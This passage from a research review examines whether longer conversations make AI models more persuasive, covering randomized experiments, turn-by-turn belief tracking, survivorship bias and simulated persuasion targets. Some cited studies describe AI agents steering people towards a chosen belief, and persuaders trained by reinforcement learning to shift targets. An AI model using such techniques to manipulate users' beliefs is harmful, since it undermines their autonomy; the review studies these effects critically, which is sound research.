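Comparisons between randomly assigned conditions are free of self-selection. The table below shows the average number of messages and the persuasive effect for some of these conditions. The rows for instructions pool message counts from all three experiments, and the rows for models come from the third experiment.

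| Randomly assigned condition | Person's messages per chat | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: deep canvassing | 7.1 | Below 8.3 pp |
| Instruction: moral reframing | 6.5 | Below 8.3 pp |
| Instruction: no particular strategy | 6.3 | 8.3 pp |
| Instruction: facts and evidence | 6.0 | 10.6 pp |
| Model: GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 6.1 | 11.8 pp |
| Model: GPT-4.5 | 5.8 | 10.5 pp |
| Model: GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 5.7 | 8.6 pp |
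| Model: Grok-3 | 5.6 | 9.1 pp |

Longer chats went with smaller effects among these four instructions, but mostly with larger effects among the models, where the two that held the longest conversations were also the most persuasive.

Neither pattern isolates the effect of an extra turn, because what the AI wrote changed as well. Longer chats might seem more persuasive from the rows for models alone, but less persuasive from the rows for instructions alone. The average number of turns is therefore a poor guide to persuasion when the content also varies.

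In two other randomized comparisons from the same experiments, chats were shorter in the more persuasive condition. In one, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent the participant that reply. With Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points. It also reduced the number of messages participants sent by 0.2 to 0.6 in each of four comparisons.

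In the other, they gave the AI information about the person. This raised the effect by 0.4 percentage points on average, and in the first set of chats people sent 6.7 messages instead of 7.1. People may stop when they feel convinced, in which case a more persuasive AI would have shorter chats. But the AI may instead have needed to ask fewer questions because it already knew the person's views, or people may have tired sooner of its more demanding replies.

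A smaller study, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, also let some participants decide when to stop. These 106 people could take between 2 and 10 turns, while another group of 32 had exactly four. Both groups changed their views more than a control group did. But the people with flexible chats also chose the proposition they discussed, while the others discussed propositions from an existing debate dataset. A difference between the two groups could therefore be due to the topic as easily as to the length of the chat.

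### How much the AI writes

Some researchers measure length by the AI's words instead of turns. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) did so in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a study of 200 Americans who wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job elsewhere when their partner liked their current city. Before writing their advice on one of the dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers told the models to help participants think without recommending anything.

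Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well descriptions of people with various values fitted them. The researchers subtracted each person's rating of social values, such as tradition and concern for others, from their rating of personal values, such as achievement and independence. Compared with the fixed text, chatting moved this score 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal values. The difference had largely disappeared after the next task, which involved no AI.

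The median first reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini, so Rahman and colleagues checked whether people who had received more words also shifted more. The slope was −0.030 points per 100 words (SE = 0.035, p = .387), so there was no sign that extra words increased the shift.

How much this null result rules out depends on the study's precision. Rahman and colleagues report that the smallest slope they had an 80 percent chance of detecting was 0.098 points per 100 words, in either direction. If later replies were as long as the first, a Claude user would have received about 500 more words than a Gemini user over five turns. At the smallest detectable slope, those extra words would change attitudes by about 0.5 points, more than the average shift in any of the three groups. If the true slope had been half as large, the study would have had about a 70 percent chance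 of missing it.

The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.04 points per 100 words. An extra 500 words could therefore have increased the shift by as much as 0.2 points, around half of the average shift, or reduced it by as much as 0.5. The result is evidence against a large benefit from longer replies but is consistent with a moderate one.

Self-selection could also hide a benefit. The number of words someone received depended partly on the randomly assigned model and partly on what the person asked. If curious people asked for more detail and were also easier to influence, the slope would come out too high. If people who asked for more detail already had settled priorities, it would come out too low. Rahman and colleagues ran the check to see whether differences in reply length distorted their comparison of the three models. They don't report adjusting the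 slope for how interested or talkative participants were.

The result also provides little evidence about the effect of the number of turns. Participants could continue to the next task only after sending five messages or reaching the ten-minute limit, and the median was five turns with every model. The AI was not arguing for a position, either. A persuasive model that writes more may add new reasons to agree with it, while a neutral one may add considerations on both sides that cancel out.

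In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) randomised the length of a persuasive AI's replies. Instructing a model to be as brief as it could while remaining persuasive roughly halved the length of its replies, but conspiracy beliefs fell about as much as they did with longer replies.

### How much the person writes

People who write more are often more engaged, which could make them easier to persuade. But people also write a lot when they disagree. Someone might write 60 words to thank the AI and ask for more evidence, or to list three faults in its argument, and the word count would be the same.

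*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a study in which an AI agent tried to move people towards a particular belief. The researchers sorted the turns of 238 participants into five categories by what the person was doing, and calculated each category's share of that person's turns. They then correlated these shares with how far the person's belief moved in the direction the agent was pushing.

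People who more often engaged without resisting moved further towards the agent's position (r = .28). People moved less if they more often expressed emotion (r = −.22), rebutted the agent's arguments (r = −.13) or tried to control how it framed the issue and behaved (r = −.13). Those who more often confronted the agent about its intentions or manipulation changed their beliefs less overall, but this behaviour was not clearly associated with the direction of the change.

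A study that related attitude change only to the number of words typed would combine these opposite associations. If some long messages came from people who were coming to agree with the AI and others from people arguing against it, the study could find no overall relationship. The relationship could also be positive for one topic and negative for another, depending on how many participants disagreed with the AI.

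These correlations are exploratory and fairly weak, and even the strongest corresponds to only about 8 percent of the variation in belief change. They also overlap, because each person's shares add up to the whole conversation, so more of one behaviour means less of the others. The correlations do not show that engaging without resistance makes people easier to persuade. Someone half convinced by the second turn has less to object to in the third, so agreement during the chat may be an early sign of the change that the final question measures. This would strengthen the positive correlation even if how people replied had no effect on their beliefs. The reported figures are simple correlations, not adjusted for how strongly people held their beliefs at the start.

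In the Hackenburg data, people who discussed neutral topics such as cats and dogs chatted for nearly as long as people whom the AI was trying to persuade. In the first set of chats, people sent an average of 6.8 messages on neutral topics and 6.9 on political ones, and the averages differed by less than one message in all four sets. Much of what determines length may therefore have little to do with the persuasion, and may instead reflect how much someone likes to chat or how thoroughly they approach paid tasks. These data suggest that an earlier neutral chat could help to predict how long someone will talk.

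Participants in the first experiment had two chats. For some, the first was a neutral chat about cats or dogs and the second was persuasive, so the researchers could check whether the people who wrote the most in the neutral chat were also the easiest to persuade in the second.

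## Beliefs recorded turn by turn: does most movement come early?

Sorting people by how long they talked means comparing different people. Researchers can avoid this by following the same person through one conversation and asking for their belief after every message from the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, asked only before and after. With a question after each message, a four-turn conversation produces a belief trajectory of six ratings:

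b_pre, b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄, b_post

Here b₁ is the rating after the AI's first message, b₂ the rating after its second, and so on.

Suppose Dana and Elif both start at 80, talk with an AI that argues against their view, and finish at 50. Dana's ratings are 80, 45, 48, 50, 50 and 50, while Elif's are 80, 80, 79, 76, 58 and 50. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation would show the same 30-point drop for both. Ratings taken after each message show that Dana had already moved 35 points after one message, while Elif had moved only 4 points after three. If both conversations had stopped after the first message, Dana would still have shown at least the full 30-point drop, but Elif would have shown no change.

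Researchers can plot the whole dose-response curve with only two groups if everyone has the same number of turns and a control group answers the same questions at the same moments. They can then calculate the persuasive effect after each message. Because the same people contribute to every point, differences between people who have long conversations and those who have short ones cannot distort the curve. But the method assumes that repeatedly rating a belief does not change it.

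### Forty people who moved and 44 who barely did

The most detailed trajectories come from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, in which Jared Moore and three colleagues present a recording method called PersuasionTrace. They collected 255 conversations with Americans recruited online, partly to compare simulated listeners with real ones. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the proposition if the rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. In four of the five groups, the conversation lasted exactly four turns.

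The researchers told GPT-5 to keep each message under 300 characters. Four such messages come to about 200 words, roughly the length of the single static message in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. So "early" in this study means the first 50 or 100 words of argument.

The published trajectories come from one group of 84 people, who all discussed the proposition "Social media are making people stupid." Before and after the conversation, they also rated several related beliefs, such as whether social media feeds shorten attention spans.

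Moore and colleagues sorted the 84 people into two clusters. In one, 44 people stayed near their starting point throughout and finished an average of 3.9 points closer to the AI's side. In the other, 40 people made a large shift early on, went part of the way back and then settled, finishing an average of 43.7 points closer. (The study gives these averages as 0.039 and 0.437 on a scale of 0 to 1.) The researchers plot the average path for each cluster but do not report how much of the shift followed the first message.

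The researchers sorted people using k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of groups, here two. They described each person by how much their belief had changed by each rating and by the number of turns, then rescaled these numbers so that each varied by a similar amount. K-means places two centres, assigns each person to the nearer one, and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

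The two clusters don't prove that there are two kinds of people, because k-means returns two groups even when the data contain no gap. If people's shifts were spread evenly from 0 to 60 points, k-means would split them at about 30 and produce groups averaging 15 and 45.

Moore and colleagues also warn that the clusters largely reflect how far people moved overall, and that finer differences in timing will need more data. This is partly because each number records the total change so far. A person who shifts 40 points after the first message and stays there has a large value at every turn. Someone who moves 4 points at once and someone who moves 4 points at the end have almost identical lists, so both land in the low-shift cluster. The early shift is an average across the people who moved far, some of whom may have moved late.

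Participants with higher starting beliefs were also more likely to be in the high-shift cluster. Their odds were about 2.8 times as high for each additional standard deviation of starting belief. Of the 84 participants, 54 began at 65 or above, so GPT-5 argued against the proposition in most conversations. Those who started higher may have moved more because they had further to fall, since someone who starts at 95 can drop 40 points more than someone who starts at 55.

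People in the high-shift cluster also received messages that appealed more to emotion. But GPT-5 was responding to what people said, so the emotional tone may have been a result of how the conversation was going as well as a cause.

### An average that no individual follows

The average shift across all 84 people was about 23 points, which is typical of neither cluster. Averaging can distort the timing of change as well as its size. In the invented example below, 16 people each receive four messages. Half never change their rating, while the rest jump 50 points at some stage, fall back 10 points by the next rating and then stay at that level.

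| Invented group | After message 1 | After message 2 | After message 3 | After message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people who never move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people who jump at message 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 people who jump at message 2 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 person who jumps at message 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 person who jumps at message 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Average of all 16 | 12.5 | 16.3 | 18.1 | 20.6 |

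As in the earlier example of people who jump 10 points at different turns, the average rises smoothly although nobody's belief rises gradually. Here, everyone who jumps before the last message also falls back, but the average still rises because new people keep jumping.

The average is still the right measure for some purposes. A campaign deciding whether to send a fourth message needs to know that it adds 2.5 points per person, not that one person moves 50 points while another slips back 10. But the average is a poor guide to when an individual conversation could end. The last three messages achieved nothing for the four people who jumped at once, and the first three had no visible effect on the person who jumped at the end.

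### Changes of stance inferred from what people write

Researchers can also use the transcript to estimate how participants' views changed from turn to turn, without asking extra questions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 266 Americans and 50 everyday controversies, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. Some participants read a static statement that opposed their view. The others debated GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side, for at least ten minutes and at least five messages.

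Jiang and colleagues use "human turn" to mean the step from one of a person's messages to the next, with one AI reply in between. They counted the written opinions that people gave before and after the chat as messages, so a conversation with ten exchanges has 11 steps. They used GPT-4.1 to classify each step by whether the person had come to agree more with the motion, had come to disagree more, or had not changed.

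On a straight line fitted across the conversation, the share of steps with a change fell by 1.6 percentage points per step, or 32 points over 20 steps. There were few changes from step 21 onwards. If the share was close to zero by then, the line implies that about a third of the first steps counted as changes.

Despite these changes, people's own ratings moved hardly more than those of the control group. On a five-point scale, the average movement in either direction was 0.87 points after a chat with the standard chatbot and 0.75 points after the static statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the changes in the transcripts may have cancelled out, because the count includes steps away from the AI's position as well as towards it. Others may have been polite concessions, since someone who writes "fair point, but" can look more agreeable than in their opening statement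 without having changed their mind.

Jiang and colleagues found that 90.3 percent of GPT-4.1's labels for people's steps matched human judgments in 25 conversations. This figure does not measure how many real changes GPT-4.1 caught, because if 85 percent of steps contained no change, a classifier that always answered "no change" would be right 85 percent of the time.

The AI's behaviour may also explain the decline. The researchers had told GPT-4o that it could revise its stance if the person made compelling points, and it did so readily. By the end it had moved an average of 1.2 points towards the person's side on the five-point scale, or about 1.5 points when it had information about the person. It was therefore probably arguing less forcefully late in the conversation. People may have stopped changing their views because the AI had stopped pressing them, rather than because further persuasion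 would have had no effect.

### Who is still talking at turn 21

The later steps also involve fewer people. The 25 conversations that the researchers checked averaged about ten human steps each (241 in total), and the longest conversation in the study had 25 steps. The shares from step 21 onwards therefore come from a small minority of participants. Because everyone had to talk for at least ten minutes, this minority probably included many people who typed quickly or sent short messages, and each of their steps may have contained less argument.

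This kind of survivorship can produce a decline by itself. Suppose 60 open-minded people change their stance on 40 percent of steps and stop after eight. Another 40 settled people change on 5 percent of steps and continue to 20. Across the whole group, stances change on 26 percent of steps up to the eighth and on 5 percent after that. The rate drops because the open-minded people have left, which can look like the end of persuasion even though no one became less likely to change.

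The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If people leave once they have made up their minds, those who remain are still undecided, and the share of changes will stay high for longer than if everyone had continued.

Researchers can check for this problem by comparing early and late steps within the same people. For example, they could take everyone who reached step 20 and compare their first ten steps with their next ten. If the share of changes falls in this group too, people leaving cannot explain the fall. The result would still apply only to people who talk for that long. Moore and colleagues' published trajectories avoid the problem because all 84 people had four turns. Stopping conversations at random would also avoid it, because chance would decide who was missing.

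### Conversations in which persuasion comes later

An early shift is more likely if the persuader starts arguing at once. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) examines conversations in which one person tried to get another to donate to charity. These conversations began with small talk and averaged 20 turns, apparently counting each message as a turn.

The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activity as the model processes a text. They trained it to distinguish successful from unsuccessful persuasion, then applied it to the first message of each conversation, the first two messages, and so on. At each stage they calculated how well the probe separated conversations that ended in a donation from those that did not.

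The probe did best around the middle of the charity conversations. Its performance was flat over turns 1 to 7, when people were greeting each other and chatting, and again over turns 16 to 19, when they were saying goodbye. In AI-written dialogues, where the persuader started persuading immediately, the probe did best in the last one or two turns.

These peaks show when the text best reveals the outcome, which may not be when a belief changes. For example, a person can be convinced at turn 5 and say so at turn 10. The probe also made mistakes. In one failed attempt, its estimate of success jumped at the end when the speakers wished each other a nice day. The charity results are also based partly on failed conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote to balance the data, because most of the original human conversations were successful.

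Even so, the charity conversations suggest that when the turning point comes depends on how the conversation is organised. A curve from a debate with GPT-5, which the researchers had told to argue actively for its side, may not apply to a chatbot that spends several turns getting to know someone.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in Britain on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most of them talked aloud with GPT-4o, for an average of about ten minutes and 16 turns. Compared with a control group, people moved 0.96 points on a scale of 0 to 10 when the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and 0.38 points the other way when it argued that feminism had gone too far.

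Frantzi and colleagues asked for opinions only before and after the conversation, so they did not record beliefs turn by turn. They did analyze the wording of each turn, converting it into numbers that represent its meaning and measuring how far the speakers drifted from their opening turns and from what the person said overall. People drifted more than the model did, but their opinions did not necessarily change more, since someone can take up a new subject in order to reject the AI's argument about it.

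When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, its wording began to move closer to the person's in later turns. The estimates for those turns are imprecise, but they fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o made more concessions as the debate went on.

### Other explanations for an early jump

The large early shift in the PersuasionTrace data could have causes other than a quick response to argument, such as regression to the mean. Ratings contain some noise because people misread the scale or answer carelessly, so an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one even if nothing happens in between.

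In most studies this noise would partly cancel out. In PersuasionTrace, the first rating also decides which side the AI takes, so drift towards the middle tends to count as persuasion. Suppose a group averages 50, with half its members averaging 75 and the other half 25. If the correlation between two successive ratings is r, the expected shift towards the middle is

25 × (1 − r)

In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, which had no conversation with the AI, the correlation was 0.94. That would give a shift of 1.5 points, while a noisier question with a correlation of 0.8 would give a shift of 5 points. The whole shift would appear at the second rating and persist in later ratings, producing an early jump followed by a plateau.

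A few points of drift cannot explain most of a 43.7-point shift. But people were placed in the high-shift cluster because they moved a lot, so it will contain a disproportionate number of people with an unusual first rating. The partial return may also be an artefact of this selection, because people who happened to give an extreme rating after an early message were more likely to end up in the cluster, and their next rating would tend to be less extreme.

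A good control group would settle much of this. In Moore and colleagues' control group, people rated a proposition while discussing something unrelated to it, such as whether dogs are better than cats. But the group had only nine people, too few to distinguish a drift of several points from chance.

The order of the arguments also affects when beliefs move. A persuader with one excellent argument and three mediocre ones will probably do best to begin with the excellent one, and most of the movement will then follow the first message. That early jump would reflect how the AI ordered its arguments, and a stronger argument held back until turn four might produce a second jump. Randomising the order would separate the effect of an argument's quality from the effect of its position.

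### What repeated questions do to the answers

The questions might also affect how reported beliefs change during the conversation. Moore and colleagues note that repeated questioning can change behaviour and may lead people to stabilise their answers. Participants in their study knew from the start that the conversation would be persuasive and that they would report their belief repeatedly. Some may have shifted their answers to please the researchers, and others may have shifted back when they felt pushed.

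All five groups rated their belief after each message, so the study cannot show what would have happened without the repeated ratings. Frantzi and colleagues were concerned that even asking several questions about feminism before the conversation could anchor people to their first position, so they asked only one and mixed it with questions on other subjects.

An older experiment without any AI tested the effect of repeated questions directly. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, told participants about a murder suspect. About nine in ten initially judged him innocent, and those people then read 12 pieces of weak evidence that he was guilty. One group gave a new verdict only at the end. Five other groups also gave verdicts along the way, after every 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 pieces. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 450 and 581 people.

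People who gave verdicts more often were generally more likely to say "innocent" every time. This is surprising, because each extra verdict is another chance to say "guilty". The pattern weakened among people who gave the most verdicts, which the researchers attribute to occasional answers that did not match what people believed.

Yearsley and Pothos had predicted the result from a model that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory. In the model, giving a verdict resets a person's opinion to that verdict. In the simplest version, the probability of answering "innocent" at all N evenly spaced verdicts is

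P(N) = cos²ᴺ(γ / N)

where γ is the total strength of the evidence. If γ is 1, the probability is 29 percent with a single verdict at the end, 59 percent with two, 78 percent with four and 92 percent with 12. The probability rises because, for small amounts of evidence, halving the evidence between verdicts cuts the chance of a switch at each verdict to about a quarter, while the number of verdicts only doubles.

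A simpler explanation is that people felt committed to what they had said. They had to justify each verdict in writing, and a screen then reminded them of their answer. PersuasionTrace does not seem to have included either step. People there gave a number from 0 to 100 and could adjust it slightly without contradicting themselves, so the effect may be weaker.

If repeated questions made people in PersuasionTrace reluctant to change their ratings, that would help explain why ratings settled after the first shift. It would not easily explain the shift itself, because people had already rated the proposition before the AI's first message, and a wish to be consistent should have kept them near that rating too. The flat part of the trajectory is therefore more doubtful than the early jump, and it may understate how much later messages would have changed ratings without the repeated questions.

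The murder experiment also provides a way to avoid the problem. Each group gave its first new verdict after a different amount of evidence, with no intermediate questions before it. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, compared these first verdicts, with 64 to 76 people at each amount. The share who still said "innocent" fell in a nearly straight line over the larger amounts of evidence, although the model that best fitted the data gave later pieces somewhat less weight. With 12 arguments of similar strength, there was no sign of an early plateau.

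Random stopping would do the same for conversations with a persuasive AI. Comparing the single ratings it produces with those of people who answer after every message would show how much repeated questioning keeps people from changing their answers.

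## Simulated conversations and what they can show about length

Measuring the dose-response curve in people takes thousands of participants, some of whom will quit or stop paying attention. Researchers can avoid these problems, and set any number of turns, by using a simulated target, which is a language model or other program that plays the person being persuaded. They can also save a conversation after two turns, record the target's attitude, then continue the same conversation and record the attitude again after turn eight. With a real person like Carla, they could observe only one of those attitudes.

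Asking for ratings after every turn is also less of a problem in a simulation. The researcher can put the question to a copy of the target and leave it out of the main conversation, so an answer after turn two can't influence the answer after turn three. It is still uncertain whether a simulated target changes its mind for the same reasons and at the same pace as a person.

### A persuader that levels off and one that keeps gaining

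In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) had three versions of a small language model argue with a target model, Qwen2.5-7B, about claims the target initially opposed. The first version had no special training. The second was trained by reinforcement learning to increase a numerical reward based on how far each message moved the target's opinion. The third, also called ToMAP, was trained the same way, but before each message it also received three objections the target might hold and a prediction of how strongly the target agreed with each.

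The target rated both the claim and its opposite from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree), and the researchers combined the two ratings:

agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

A target that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 scores 0.25. If it becomes neutral about both, its score rises to 0.5, which the researchers count as a shift of 25 points.

After three turns, the average shift was 8.4 points for the untrained persuader, 14.7 for the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 19.2 for ToMAP. The researchers then extended the conversations to ten turns. The shift produced by the ordinarily trained persuader levelled off after about three turns and later shrank, while ToMAP's kept growing. By turn ten, ToMAP was 10.6 points ahead of the ordinarily trained persuader and 11.9 ahead of the untrained one. Ordinary training therefore added only about 1 point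 at turn ten, compared with 6 in the three-turn experiment.

All three persuaders faced the same target, so the plateau cannot have been a fixed limit on how far that target would move. Han, Liu and You suggest repetition as a cause. They measured the share of eight-token sequences (tokens are words or parts of words) in a message that had already appeared in earlier messages. Late in ordinary training this overlap reached 12 percent, while the versions that considered objections repeated themselves less. Training penalized overlap above 10 percent, but the penalty at 12 percent was only 0.002, compared with a possible reward of 1 for persuading the target.

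The researchers measured this overlap during training, when conversations lasted three turns, so its link to the later plateau is an inference. Counting shared word sequences also misses arguments repeated in different words, a problem that *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) describes in debates between models. The ordinary persuader may also have plateaued because it had never been trained on conversations longer than three turns. ToMAP hadn't either, so the length of the training conversations cannot explain the difference alone. But the list of objections may have helped ToMAP handle unfamiliar situations as well as find new arguments.

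### Stronger and weaker models over six turns

Han, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ψ-Bench*, tested five models in six-turn debates with a simulated target that had an invented personality. They had a judge model score the persuader's influence on a nine-point scale, based on the first turn, then the first two turns, and so on. Scores for stronger models kept rising, while those for weaker models levelled off sooner.

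Smaller models sometimes repeated similar arguments late in the debate. This lowered their scores for conversation quality and for tailoring arguments to the target, but did not always lower their influence scores, which should also fall if repetition causes plateaus. The judge may not have detected a loss of influence, because it scored a transcript and the researchers did not use the target's own ratings. A score can also rise with length because later replies make an earlier change of mind more obvious.

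### Longer messages that contain no more argument

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, varied the length of a single message instead of the number of turns. One model tried to talk another out of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The target was Qwen2.5-7B, the same model as in the ten-turn ToMAP conversations. The persuader succeeded 65.8 percent of the time with its reasoning included (362 tokens on average) and 46.3 percent of the time without it.

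The researchers then replaced the reasoning with filler of various lengths. Success rates rose with length even when the filler meant nothing:

| Filler in place of reasoning | Success with 20 tokens | Success with 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Empty padding | 47.0% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 66.2% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 62.3% | 77.1% |

Stating the conclusion once amid 362 tokens of padding worked about 73 percent of the time, and stating it ten times worked no better. Substituting another model's reasoning about the same question cut the success rate to 32.4 percent, so content still mattered.

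These results make it harder to interpret simulations in which attitude change grows with the number of turns. The simulated target usually receives the whole conversation as input before each reply, so the input grows with every turn. Its attitude might keep moving partly because there is more text, even if the persuader adds no new argument. Zhao and colleagues tested only single messages, so it is unclear whether length has the same effect when text builds up over several turns. People seem less sensitive to length. When Costello and colleagues halved the length of an AI's replies, conspiracy beliefs fell about as much as they had with full-length replies.

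### Running out of arguments, or reaching the listener's limit

The ToMAP experiment suggests that a plateau can have a cause on either side of the conversation. Suppose turn j contains aⱼ new arguments, each of which moves the listener by rⱼ points, and that repeated arguments have no effect. The total effect after d turns is then

E(d) = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a_d r_d

The curve flattens if the listener stops responding (r falls to zero) or the persuader runs out of new arguments (a falls to zero). Attitude ratings show only the product of r and a, so they can't distinguish between these causes. The difference matters because a better-prepared persuader could get past the plateau only if it was caused by a lack of arguments.

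*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports a similar contrast among models that evaluate other models' work. Repeating the same mild challenge soon stopped changing their verdicts, while challenges that adapted to their replies kept changing them. Simulated conversations can also stall for reasons that may not apply to people. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps, with each model producing text similar to what it had just received. A person who heard the same point three times would probably object or change the subject. Those models had no instructions and wrote at most 50 tokens at a time, so models with a persuasive goal may repeat themselves less.

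An experiment with people could separate the two causes. Researchers would prepare eight distinct arguments on an issue and randomise their order, so that later arguments were no weaker on average. Everyone would start with four turns, each containing one new argument. The software would then randomly assign people to one of three conditions:

- four more turns with the remaining arguments
- four more turns restating the first four arguments in new words
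- an immediate end to the conversation

Messages in the two longer conditions would be the same length, and everyone would rate their attitude once, at the end. If new arguments added 3 percentage points and restatements added nothing, a persuader with only four arguments would reach a plateau while its listeners could still be persuaded further. If neither added anything, the listeners would have reached their limit. If restatements added as much as new arguments, repetition or time spent talking would be enough to produce the extra attitude change. With the standard deviation of 18 points assumed earlier, detecting a 2-point difference between two conditions would take about 1,300 people in each.

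Listeners may also become harder to persuade as a conversation goes on, because they can lose trust in the persuader. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants answered ten quiz questions while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer to each. At first they followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. That lead shrank by about 1 point per question.

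Claude's vocabulary did not become less varied over the quiz, although a model that coded the conversations rated Claude's phrasing and rhetoric as more repetitive than that of human persuaders. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers, when it was 1.6 points per question. Participants followed Claude's advice 72.6 percent of the time overall, but 60.5 percent after they had confidently rejected one of its false arguments. The same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference, which suggests that the gap is not only due to people who reject a false argument being harder to persuade. Every question was on a new subject, so the decline happened across a series of short conversations and may not occur within a single long one.

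### How closely simulated targets resemble people

Moore and colleagues used PersuasionTrace to record people's beliefs turn by turn, and they also built three simulated targets. The first was an ordinary language model, and the second was a language model whose instructions described how several related beliefs affect one another. The third used a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each belief and updates it by fixed rules. It used language models only to break the persuader's messages into separate claims and to write the target's replies.

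The researchers tested each target with a naive persuader that sent the same sentence every turn, stating that the proposition was true or that it was false. They calculated

excess movement = average movement with the naive persuader − average movement with GPT-5

The ordinary target and the one with beliefs described in its instructions both moved more when a naive persuader merely repeated a claim than when GPT-5 argued for it. The differences were 0.076 and 0.098, respectively, on a scale of 0 to 1. The Bayesian target moved 0.069 less with the naive persuader than with GPT-5. In one case about internet censorship, the ordinary target moved 0.3 points out of 100 with GPT-5 and 89 points with the naive persuader, from the same starting belief.

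The measure counts movement in either direction, so some of the excess could come from targets moving away from the persuader's side. The researchers also didn't test the naive persuader on people, so the experiment didn't establish that four identical sentences would persuade people less than GPT-5 does, though that is reasonable to expect.

The choice of target also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues compared the naive persuader with five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The naive persuader came second of six against the ordinary target, first against the target with beliefs in its instructions, and last against the Bayesian target.

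Three-turn results from Han, Liu and You show similar reversals. These are the average shifts, in points, across their three collections of topics:

| Persuader | Qwen2.5 target | Llama 3.1 target | Phi-4 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

The ten-turn comparison used only Qwen2.5, the model the persuaders had trained against. With another target, a different persuader might have levelled off, because the effect of training varied by target. The persuader with ordinary training did better than ToMAP against Llama 3.1 but worse than an untrained persuader against Phi-4.

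Comparisons with human data have not yet tested the effect of length. Human readers of 100 ToMAP conversations correctly inferred the target's stated attitude 78 percent of the time. This shows that the target's ratings fit what it wrote, but not that a person would have responded the same way. Han, Du and colleagues replaced the last reply in real online debates with one from their simulated target. With the simulated replies, the judge's scores ranked a debate that had changed the person's mind above one that had not 67 percent of the time. The figure was 96 percent with the real replies, and guessing would give 50 percent. They also compared 50 conversations involving five people with matching simulated ones. The average influence scores were close (4.94 and 4.77) and the scores had a correlation of 0.45, but these conversations averaged only three turns.

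Moore and colleagues gave each simulated target the starting beliefs of real participants and compared its final beliefs with those of other people who had started from similar positions. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian target and 0.145 for both of the others, a difference the researchers consider too small to be decisive. The error covers only final beliefs and total changes, so a target could score well even if its beliefs changed at the wrong time. A judge model that also received the turn-by-turn ratings scored the Bayesian target 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary model. This score reflects an overall impression of the conversation and does not measure whether beliefs changed at the right turn.

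Models and people may differ in when they are persuaded. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, GPT-4o's changes of stance declined by 1.1 percentage points per step, compared with 1.6 for people's. When Jaipersaud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to find the turn at which persuasion happened, that turn was usually nearer the end in AI-written dialogues than in human conversations about charity.

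For the Bayesian target, the update rule partly determines the curve's shape. A supporting claim multiplies the odds of the belief it addresses, so the effect of each turn can grow or shrink depending on where the belief starts. If each turn multiplies the odds by 1.5, a belief that starts at 10 percent rises by 4, 6, 7 and 9 points over four turns, while one that starts at 50 percent rises by 10, 9, 8 and 6 points. The published equations don't reduce the effect of a claim the target has already heard, although the model that scores the claims might.

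Researchers could make simulated length curves more informative by running a naive persuader for the same number of turns. Any rise in its curve would show how far the target moves without new arguments. They could also repeat the comparison with several targets. But all of Moore and colleagues' simulated conversations lasted four turns, so even their best target has not been tested at two different lengths. Until a simulated target reproduces people's ratings turn by turn in both short and long conversations, researchers cannot use the turn at which its curve flattens to estimate when people stop changing their minds.

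## Experiments that set the format or length in advance

As of December 2026, searches of research databases and the web had not found an experiment that randomly assigned people to longer or shorter conversations with the same persuasive model. The 2026 study of support for refugees compared AI interventions with different numbers of rounds, but the interventions also differed in other ways.

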